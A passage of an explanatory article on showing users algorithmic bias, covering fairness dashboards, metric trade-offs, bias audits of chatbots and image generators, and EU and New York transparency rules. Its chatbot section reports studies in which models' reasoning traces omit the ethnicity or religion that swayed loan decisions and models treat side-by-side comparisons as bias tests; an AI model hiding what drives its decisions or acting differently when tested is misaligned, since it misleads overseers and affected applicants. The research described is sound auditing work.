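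Two earlier surveys without a dashboard had mixed results on whether more confident people understood fairness metrics better. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann et al., 2020) explained the metrics as rules that a manager had to follow, such as making job offers to men and women in proportion to the number who applied, and tested whether people could apply them. Confidence and comprehension had a correlation of 0.39 among 147 people who saw this simple rule, but there was no relationship among 349 people who saw one of four rules, some of them harder.

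In the larger survey, people who understood a rule less well also objected to it slightly less. The correlation was only about 0.11, but when an organisation presents a fairness metric to staff or applicants and hears no complaints, some of them may not have understood the metric well enough to disagree.

### A short list or everything at once

FairAware's home page starts with three groups. A short list saves effort but may discourage people from looking at anything else. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 16 people who build machine-learning models for a living, so lay users might react differently.

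Each participant checked two fictional systems for rating employees. The program calculated ten measures for every combination of gender and ethnicity, such as how often the system correctly recognised excellent employees. It reported a measure as a possible bias if the group's result differed significantly from everyone else's. One version of the screen listed only the 12 reported measures, and users had to click a group's name to see the rest. The other version displayed every measure and highlighted the same 12 in yellow. Participants had up to ten minutes with each version to mark whatever deserved further investigation.

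| | List of reported measures | All measures, with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Reported measures marked | 8.19 | 7.31 |
| Unreported measures marked | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Minutes spent | 6.58 | 7.73 |

Only the difference in unreported measures was statistically significant. Participants marked a quarter as many unlisted measures with the list as without it, even though they knew they could click to see more.

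They had sensible reasons for going beyond the program's choices. Some picked extreme results, such as a group in which the system rated nobody as excellent. One worried most about employees whom the system wrongly rated as below standard, because that mistake could do the most harm. Another noticed that a group with low accuracy had very little training data. A significance test doesn't measure how much harm an error does, and it often misses large gaps in small groups.

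A program that runs 100 tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair system will raise about five false alarms by chance. The study had no list of known biases to check people's answers against, so it can't show whether the extra measures they marked were real problems or distractions.

Some participants found the full display overwhelming. Eight people preferred the list and seven preferred the full display. Law and colleagues recommend a full display with highlights when missing a bias would be serious and there are few measures to check, and a list when there are many measures and less at stake. They leave open what to do when there are many measures and missing a bias would be serious, which is close to the situation of a large lender or employer.

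A label that calls a model unfair can also outweigh the data beside it. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two investment models. One paid men and women the same, while the other paid one gender more but had a higher average return. With plain bar charts, people chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. This rose to 54.2% when the researchers labeled the other model "unfair to a specific gender", and fell to 25.4% when they put that label on the fair model, even though its bars showed equal returns for men and women.

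People may have noticed the bias and still chosen the biased model because it paid more on average. But the false label changed their choices, so if a dashboard highlights the wrong group, many users will probably believe it.

It is less clear whether people choose the fair model more often with text or with charts. In the largest of these experiments, with 1,326 people, participants chose it 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw them as bars. In a second experiment, which used fewer combinations of returns, participants chose it more often with bars, but by less than two percentage points.

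### Who chooses the groups and the metrics?

Data scientists usually decide what a dashboard measures, and they tend to start with legally protected attributes. People affected by a model's decisions may have other concerns. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people without AI training write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model.

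They wrote 47, of which 15 applied a standard metric unchanged, and 13 of those concerned features that the law doesn't protect. One person wanted unskilled workers who were good credit risks to be as likely to get a good rating as other good credit risks. Another wanted protection for people over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this data normally protect only the young. Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) also objected to features that seemed to have little to do with the ability to repay, such as whether an applicant has a telephone.

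A dashboard limited to gender, race and age would show nothing about most of these concerns. Letting users define the groups solves that problem, but people who examine more groups will find more gaps by chance, and a company could redraw its age bands until a gap looked small.

Some criteria also wouldn't achieve what the people who wrote them wanted. Ten of the 47 required the model to leave out features such as gender. Leaving out a feature makes the model's list of inputs look fair, but any proxies for that feature remain in the model.

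### Why metrics conflict

Even people who agree on the groups may have to choose between metrics. Take 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. Suppose a lender can predict perfectly who will repay:

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Impact ratio | Good applicants approved in A | Good applicants approved in B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
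| Approve everyone who would repay | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Approve equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 83% | 100% | 20 |

The policy that makes no mistakes fails the 80% rule. Approving both groups at the same rate satisfies the rule, but the lender then has to refuse ten people in group A who would repay and approve ten in group B who wouldn't. Another metric, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who would repay, and by that standard the same-rate policy is unfair to group A. When groups differ this much in how many people would repay, even a perfect lender can't satisfy both metrics.

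Reducing the gap in a model's errors between groups can increase its total errors. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents an interface for exploring this trade-off in predictions of reoffending. Across the models it offered, reducing the disparity in errors between Black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651. The interface helped people without expertise in algorithms understand the trade-off, but they still chose very different models.

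### When a gap may not be bias

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome a model tries to predict, such as cancer. Differences in base rates can produce gaps between groups in almost any metric. Suppose 5% of group A and 20% of group B have cancer. A model that predicts that everyone is healthy will be right for 95% of group A and 80% of group B. A dashboard would show a 15-point gap in accuracy, although the model makes the same prediction for every patient.

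Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. Gaps can still matter when base rates differ, because unfair treatment may have caused the difference. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* summarises an analysis of COMPAS records in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested. Part of that difference could come from how police work, in which case a model that predicts arrests accurately would reproduce it.

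The same question comes up with FairAware's invented data, in which women had fewer skills on record than men. The program matched candidates to vacancies by their skills, and the researchers counted the resulting gap as bias. One user could have understood the gap and still considered it a fair reflection of the records, while another could have objected that women often have skills their records leave out.

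The infra-marginality study tested how such information affects people's judgement. Its 85 participants, most of whom had a technical background, read about a system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one version, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems, which were 88% accurate for both races, 83% accurate for both, or 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

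Participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both races when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy, but there was weaker evidence that they preferred it to the system that gave both races the higher accuracy.

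That last preference would be odd if taken literally, because raising Race B to 88% helps some patients and harms nobody. Participants may have doubted that the increase was possible. The researchers suggest that people used the separate models' results as a baseline for judging everything else.

The amount of training data also mattered. When the race with lower accuracy also had less data, the preference for keeping the gap was no longer statistically significant. The preference was clearer when that race had more data and a shortage could not explain the gap. Participants seem to have considered why the gap existed before deciding whether it was fair.

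The study varied accuracy but not base rates, which the researchers thought would confuse people, so it doesn't show whether lay users could interpret base rates on a dashboard. Users who can't see base rates may mistake a real difference between groups for bias, but showing base rates may lead users to accept an unfair difference as a fact about the group.

### Would a built-in quiz help?

Verheyden and colleagues propose adding short comprehension checks to dashboards. For example, users could answer a pop-up question about whether the overall score would rise, fall or stay the same if a group's balance got worse, and get an explanation if they were wrong. They also suggest that when people set a fairness policy together, the opinions of those who understand the metrics should carry more weight. They have not tested either idea.

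It is hard to tell who understands the tool without testing them, which is a reason for checks. Confidence was a weak guide, and clicks and page visits didn't predict test scores, perhaps because lost users and curious users click on the same things. People who named the home page as most helpful scored higher, averaging 58.1% compared with 39.3% for everyone else, but that preference is only a rough guide to any one person's understanding. Metrics are also easy to misread. Verheyden and colleagues themselves describe the belief that a high impact ratio means a fair algorithm as a misunderstanding, but by their own definition a higher ratio means a smaller gap.

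A short quiz may miss many misunderstandings. Before the tasks, 40 of the 70 participants picked the right meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. But 16 of those 40 scored zero when they were next asked to explain the term in their own words, even though they could still see the list. Good questions are also hard to write. Saha and colleagues started with nine questions for each fairness rule and, for the hardest rule, found only four reliable enough to keep.

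Test scores didn't predict who found the worst-off group, so a check that kept low scorers from using the dashboard would have excluded people who could find that group. Understanding probably matters more for harder tasks, such as choosing between two systems when the metrics disagree, but testing this would require an experiment in which only some users get the quiz and everyone then faces the same choice.

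Giving more weight to the opinions of people who pass the test is riskier than offering an explanation to those who fail. In the survey by Saha and colleagues, people with a university degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. A policy group that weighted opinions by test score would therefore tend to reduce the influence of less educated people, who may have more to lose from a biased hiring or lending system. Someone who can't define consistency may still know from experience that employers treat a gap in a CV as a sign of laziness, and no question about the overall score would reveal that knowledge.

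## How can users see bias in chatbots and image generators?

A dashboard needs a record of many comparable decisions, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice or an image generator for a picture usually gets one output and has nothing to compare it with. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a doctor and gets a man. This picture hardly helps the user tell whether the generator draws men 50% or 90% of the time, because a man is a likely result either way. Five pictures help more. All five would be men about 3% of the time if the generator drew men at the 50% rate, and about 59% of the time at the 90% rate.

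Some bias is visible in a single image. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a list of 17 stereotypes about disabled people into those that one image can show, such as a person who looks pitiful, and those that appear only across a set, such as a disproportionate number of wheelchairs.

Chatbots also give different answers to the same question. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how well an advert suited a search query, ten times for each query. For engineering jobs, a query that referred to men got one "good" and nine "fair" ratings, and the same query about women got three "fair" and seven "bad". The researchers selected this case because the difference was large. Even so, a user who tried each query once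 would get the same rating for both about 27% of the time.

### A plausible reason for either decision

Many chatbots can display a reasoning trace with the answer. A user might look there for signs of bias, but a fluent trace can leave out something that influenced the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564 and wanted $115,486 for a motorcycle. One version described him as Caucasian and the other as African American.

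The model rejected the first version, and its reasoning described the income as implausible for a janitor and a possible sign of fraud. It approved the second version and described the same income as "a strong income level". Across all the applications where changing the ethnicity changed the decision, the reasoning cited ethnicity only 1.7% of the time.

A loan officer who read either trace alone would find little wrong with it. The income is odd for a janitor, so the argument for rejection may be the better one. The problem is that the model used that argument against only one of the two men.

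*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias in five models, also found that logically correct reasoning sometimes led to biased answers. Openly biased statements were one of several patterns associated with biased answers, so a filter that searched reasoning traces for sexist remarks would miss many cases.

### How to find what the reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin and colleagues built an automatic test that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. They used it on seven models and three tasks: hiring (1,336 résumés), loan approval (2,500 applications) and university admissions (1,500 applications). In each task the model writes its reasoning and then a yes-or-no decision. The test has four steps:

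1. A program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes attributes that might sway a biased person, such as gender or writing style. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. Another language model rewrites each input in two versions that should differ only in one attribute. "Christopher" and "he", for example, become "Christina" and "she". A further check discards attributes whose versions differ in other ways too, which removed 42% of the candidates.
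3. The tested model decides on both versions, and the program counts how often the decision changes in each direction.
4. A language model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of them cite the attribute as a factor, the program drops it, because a reader could have seen it. The program also drops attributes that the model cites this often in its ordinary answers.

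The third step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both versions get the same decision. If $b$ pairs change in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the attribute makes no difference, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. To limit false alarms from testing many attributes, the researchers divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, the threshold for each would be 0.05%.

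In one loan application, changing a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version, but in the other it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither reasoning trace mentioned religion. Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning mentioned religion as a factor in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

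One such pair proves little by itself. The researchers ran the models with some randomness, so two answers could differ even if religion had no effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 350 of the 2,500 pairs changed, some 221 in favour of the minority religion and 129 against it:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(221-129)^2}{221+129} \approx 24$$

A value this large would occur by chance about once in a million. But more than a third of the changed decisions went against the overall tendency. A user who tried both versions of one application would most likely see no change, and might see a change in the misleading direction.

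The researchers also checked the test by planting biases in a model. The test detected 34 of the 40 biases they told the model to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 they told it to state openly. However, the 30% threshold is a matter of choice, and an attribute cited in the reasoning for a quarter of the changed cases still counts as unmentioned.

### Which attributes changed decisions?

Every gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues detected favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The test also found biases that earlier researchers had not looked for by hand. One model, QwQ-32B, preferred candidates who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it. Two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language or had no grammatical errors.

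The researchers call any systematic shift in decisions a bias, whether or not it is unfair, so a person still has to judge whether each one is fair. For example, knowing Spanish could be a legitimate advantage in some jobs, but error-free English is weak evidence of whether someone will repay a loan and could act as a proxy for national origin.

The effects may run in this direction because companies train models to avoid discriminating against disadvantaged groups and overcorrect. Arcuschin and colleagues had no direct evidence for this, but *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) provides some. Models given further training to follow human norms and preferences were far more sensitive to demographic details than models that had only learned from ordinary text. The study also found that language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised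 disabled ones, so any overcorrection did not extend to every disadvantaged group. The direction also varies by task. In the advertising study, GPT-4o's ratings favoured men for both engineering jobs and loans.

Models differ in how openly they mention such attributes. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok's reasoning is therefore more informative, but its decisions aren't necessarily fairer. In loan cases, it sometimes noted an applicant's heritage and called it irrelevant. The program often counted such remarks as citing the attribute and dropped the attribute from the results, even though heritage may still have affected the decision.

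### Do newer models show the same effects?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much smaller differences in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests described job applicants, credit files and emergency patients that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than white names (95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often).

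The newer models may treat names more evenly, but the two studies are hard to compare. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested explicit statements of ethnicity and religion, while Vohra and Ravikiran used only names. Vohra and Ravikiran drew their applications from just 12 profiles per task, and a name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the case is borderline. They also switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could, so their main results don't show whether newer models' reasoning traces leave out what influenced a decision.

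*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) used 572 CVs to audit JEV, a model built for making decisions, and leading generative models. The audit still found small but measurable demographic biases, particularly when a CV signalled a group indirectly through a name.

### What a chatbot could show

None of these studies put its results in front of users, but an interface could do so. One option is a short summary of the tests beside the answer:

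> In tests on 2,500 loan applications, this model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning rarely mentioned religion.

The summary would have to match the task. Arcuschin and colleagues found that good English influenced loan decisions but seldom appeared in the reasoning. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but it appeared in the reasoning in 79% of answers. The developer would also have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

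Another option is a button that reruns the user's own request with a different name or pronoun and counts the decisions. It would take about 97 runs of each version to tell a 60% approval rate from a 40% one, which is too many to do by hand but feasible for a program.

The program should send each version separately. When Vohra and Ravikiran put identical applications with different names side by side, the models ranked them equal every time, as they did when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models described such a request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked what it was for. A user who pasted in four copies of a CV under four names would therefore get a reassuring tie that doesn't show how the model treats real candidates.

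If the applications differ in quality, the program also has to shuffle their order. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places on average, which is similar to or larger than the largest effect of race or gender in the study.

With either display, a loan officer would learn only that the reasons on the screen may be incomplete, not whether the janitor should get the loan.

### Does the format of the reasoning matter?

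Developers can also change how a reasoning trace looks, for example by dividing it into a plan and a solution. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 people recruited through university classes. The researchers used arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the traces. Participants had to point to the faulty step or answer that there was none.

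| Format | Preferred overall | Saw an error in a correct trace | Found the planted error | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
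| Filled-in template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors, and plain step-by-step reasoning was the best. People most often named the series of smaller problems as the format that best supports critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms.

The differences in false alarms are weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with about 2 of 26 people for plain reasoning and 5 of 24 for the series of smaller problems, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The differences in how often people found errors are larger, but the formats did not all have errors in the same problems. For the factual questions, the researchers could plant errors in only two of the six.

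These errors also differed from the bias in the loan decisions. A careful reader can find a wrong calculation on the screen, but the janitor's two traces contained no wrong sum and didn't mention the influence of his ethnicity. A clearer format can't help people find an influence that the trace omits, and it could make the omission more harmful. People said they were most willing to rely on plain reasoning, which is good only if the trace includes the real reason.

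### Looking at many images at once

People can take in dozens of generated images at a glance, much faster than they can read dozens of chatbot answers. Several tools make use of this.

*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) describes ViBEx, a tool that generates 50 images for each of two descriptions, such as "woman" and "man", and displays them in a grid. The user then types a trait to check, such as "smiling". A separate model scores how well each image matches the trait, and colour shows which group the trait is more associated with. The scoring model may be biased too, so the user can check its scores against the images.

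In four interviews, experts in AI and ethics used ViBEx to find biases in the generator Stable Diffusion 3 that earlier research had not described. The interviews don't show whether people without this background could do the same, or whether the experts would have found the same biases with the grid alone. MIRAGE, another tool, puts several generators' pictures for the same prompt side by side. This makes differences between generators easy to see, but a bias they all share could look normal.

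In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) merged a set of images into one portrait. Their program generates many pictures for a prompt such as "a doctor", discards faces that don't look straight ahead, lines up the eyes, and gives each pixel the median colour across the set. They made portraits for 40 prompts with the generator Stable Diffusion XL. A classifier classified only six of the portraits as women, and the portraits for criminal and marginalised identities had darker skin than those for white-collar jobs.

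The researchers then showed 291 people in the United States either the portraits or a table of the same results. Both groups reported substantial gender and skin-tone bias, and their trust in AI outputs fell by similar amounts. Participants spent 56 seconds looking at the portraits and 83 seconds looking at the table. Some may have answered from existing beliefs about AI, and nobody saw results from an unbiased generator, so the study can't show how often a portrait would suggest bias where there was none.

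A median also hides how large a bias is. If a pixel is dark in 51 of 100 pictures and light in the other 49, the median is dark, as it would be if all 100 were dark. A generator that slightly favours one group can therefore produce nearly the same portrait as one that excludes everyone else. Showing the grid or a count beside the portrait would let the user tell the two generators apart.

### Letting a program choose what to check

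With a grid or a portrait, someone still has to think of the right prompt and know what to look for. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to suggest what to look for. For any prompt, the model proposes possible biases and rewrites the prompt to specify each alternative, such as a male or a female programmer. The program then makes 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each rewritten one, and measures how similar the sets are.

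Suppose the pictures of "a programmer" have a similarity score of 0.8 with those of a male programmer and 0.3 with those of a female one. The average is 0.55, and each score is 0.25 away from it. The largest possible distance, with scores of 1 and 0, is 0.5, so the bias score is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The user can also see which features were most common in each set. In user studies, the tool's results were consistent with people's judgements.

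*MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of prompt. The program starts with a batch of prompts, scores the images each one produces, and keeps the prompts with the most bias. A language model writes variations on these, the program adds some random new prompts, and the cycle repeats. To score a prompt, the program compares its images with a list of plausible interpretations written by a language model. The more interpretations that have no matching image, the more biased the prompt is scored.

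This definition of bias is broad. For "a photo of a nurse", all three generators the researchers examined produced mostly women, and one also made nearly all its pictures black and white. To check the score, the researchers used it to rank professions by how biased their pictures were, then compared the ranking with US labour statistics on who does each job. The correlation of 0.72 supports the score for bias in pictures of jobs, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the bias themselves.

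### Coaching people as they write

Another approach is to intervene before users generate an image, much as other interfaces warn people about errors before they use a decision aid. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness* with 344 people who asked an image generator for any character they liked. One group got coaching on how to make their prompts more inclusive, a second on how to make them more detailed, and a third got no coaching.

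Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a request for beautiful girls in the forest. The tool warned that the wording defines female beauty mainly by physical appearance and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

People who received the inclusive coaching reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than those who received no coaching, and more confidence that they could write good prompts than either of the other groups. But awareness was self-reported, and someone who has just read a warning about AI bias may well report being aware of it. The published results don't show that participants became better at spotting bias in a picture.

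Both kinds of coaching frustrated people more than no coaching did, so the interruption itself probably caused some of the annoyance. Some participants resented feeling reprimanded, and even a request for "a cute toad" triggered a warning. Others complained that they still got biased pictures after the tool criticised their prompts. Sundar suggested letting users switch the coaching off, though people who never think about bias might be the first to do so.

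The coaching can also remove information that counteracted the generator's own tendencies. Replacing "girls" with "individuals" means the prompt no longer specifies a gender. The prompts Ding and colleagues used didn't specify one either, and most of the resulting portraits looked male.

Mack and colleagues tested whether teaching people about stereotypes changed their choice of images. They asked 103 people to imagine preparing a presentation about disabled people and to rate how likely they were to use each of ten AI-generated images. Some then read a page explaining four kinds of stereotype with examples, some saw an AI model's comments on each image, some got both, and some got neither. Everyone then rated the images again.

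The page made people significantly less likely to choose stereotyped images, compared with conditions without it. Choices between specific pictures are more informative than answers to a general question about awareness, although nobody had to make a real presentation. However, many participants felt that the person in the picture had to "look" disabled, and some would accept a stereotype to achieve that. In a separate study with ten people who could generate their own images, some recognised a stereotype and tried to remove it but struggled to write a prompt that worked.

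## Does required transparency lead to fairer treatment in practice?

The companies behind chatbots and image generators can mostly choose whether to show users evidence of bias. In some other areas, the law requires disclosure. An employer may have to publish figures on how a hiring tool treats different groups, or a bank may have to tell applicants why it refused them. These disclosures can make decisions fairer only if people act on what they learn.

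For required transparency to lead to fairer treatment, someone first has to see the information and understand it. That person also needs a way to act on it, such as appealing, complaining to a regulator or switching to another lender. Then the organisation that uses the system has to respond by correcting the decision or the system itself.

People drop out at every stage between disclosure and a corrected decision. Suppose a biased model wrongly refuses loans to 200 women. Of these, 100 learn that the lender used a model, 40 understand enough to suspect bias, 10 complain, and the lender reverses 5 of the refusals. Disclosure has helped 2.5% of the women. But if one of the ten complaints leads the lender to fix the model, every later applicant benefits. The operator's response can therefore matter more than the number of people who object.

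### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, sets detailed disclosure duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement, courts and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Under the Act, a system's developer is its "provider", and an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer, is its "deployer".

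*Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes online, deal with what people learn about a system and what they can do about it.

| Article | Who benefits | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Deployers | Instructions that cover accuracy, known risks to fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups |
| 14 | Staff who oversee the system | A design, including interface tools, that lets them interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and override the system |
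| 26 | People subject to a decision | Notice that an Annex III system makes the decision or helps to make it |
| 86 | People who consider that a decision has harmed them | A clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision |

Under the Act, a bank may receive figures on how well a system works for each group, while a refused applicant receives an explanation of one decision. In the earlier loan example, refused applicants in group B needed three times as much extra income as those in group A. Each of them could get a truthful explanation under Article 86 without learning about this gap.

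Deployers are better placed to see a pattern, but the words "when appropriate" make it debatable when a provider has to report results by group. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it has to tell the authorities and stop using the system.

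Article 14 gives overseers the means to reject bad advice but doesn't ensure that they will recognise it. The clinicians in the heat-map experiment could ignore the biased model, but their accuracy still fell. None of the four articles limits the gap between groups in the final decisions. Discrimination law may do so, but someone has to discover the gap first.

### When the duties apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates.

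It is less clear when the right to an explanation, set out in Article 86, takes effect. The EU did not postpone the chapter containing the article, and the reference website artificialintelligenceact.eu, on its page *Article 86*, gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether an applicant could use the right if a bank refused them today.

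Many existing systems may escape the duties for longer. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market at the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 can still sell new copies in 2030 without meeting the new requirements, provided the tool's design hasn't changed significantly. The exemption refers to the whole Act except its list of banned practices, so it may also remove the right to an explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

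Before the EU adopted the delay, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that it could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. The number left outside depends on how often companies redesign their products and what regulators count as a significant change.

The 2026 changes also affect who can look for bias. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and religion, but the new Article 4a lets providers and deployers of AI systems use it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the change does not require anyone to look for bias.

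Training requirements have weakened. The original Act required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### New York's published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 instead makes employers publish results for whole groups. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit every year, post it publicly and tell candidates that it uses the tool. DCI Consulting explains in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city can impose civil penalties for violations.

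The audits report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but none of the duties sets a minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 for women has met the disclosure requirement, and any improvement has to come from candidates, courts, journalists or the employer itself. The ratios also do not cover age, although FairAware's invented data included an age bias.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

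*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide from RiskTemplate, reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the regulator, the DCWP, had found one. The regulator had therefore missed nearly everything that a second reviewer found. The counts are much weaker evidence about how many employers broke the law. The 17 instances may involve fewer than 17 companies, because one company can fail in several ways, and the auditors described the violations only as potential. The counts also can't be scaled up to every employer in the city without knowing how the auditors chose the 32.

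One reason is that outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law or doesn't use such a tool. The DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The summary adds that job applicants are often unaware that AI has screened them. Those applicants have no reason to look for an audit or complain that one is missing.

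New York City has a similar problem with its own systems. A later state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, as Route Fifty reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully or using more AI, but in either case the list could still be incomplete.

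### Explanations and the decision to appeal

People are kept from objecting to an AI tool when its use is hidden from them. Even when they know that AI played a part, an explanation can keep them from objecting by making the decision easier to accept. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied this with 859 adults in the UK, according to the November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, on ResponseSource.

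Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read a process explanation of how the AI worked, some read an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. All the ratings used seven-point scales:

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
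| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

Explanations reduced people's distrust but did not make them enthusiastic. Even with an explanation, cognitive trust was barely above the midpoint of 4, and affective trust was below it. People also still leaned towards an appeal, though less strongly than without an explanation.

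The researchers attribute the change mainly to people's sense that the procedure was fair and, above all, that they were respected. In their analysis, respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations signal that a court respects people's need to understand a decision. Feeling respected is a benefit in itself, but people can feel it without checking whether the AI's reasons were good, so their trust may rise just as much when the reasons are bad.

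Fewer appeals are desirable when the rulings are sound, because people avoid months of expense and worry and the court has more time for other cases. But someone who accepts a biased ruling may lose the only chance to correct it, since a defendant can't switch courts the way a customer can switch banks. Appeals can also reveal a pattern if higher courts see similar complaints about the same system.

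Take 100 invented people who lose their cases, 80 through sound rulings and 20 through biased ones. Assume that every appeal against a biased ruling succeeds:

| What people receive | Appeals against sound rulings | Appeals against biased rulings | Total appeals | Biased rulings left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
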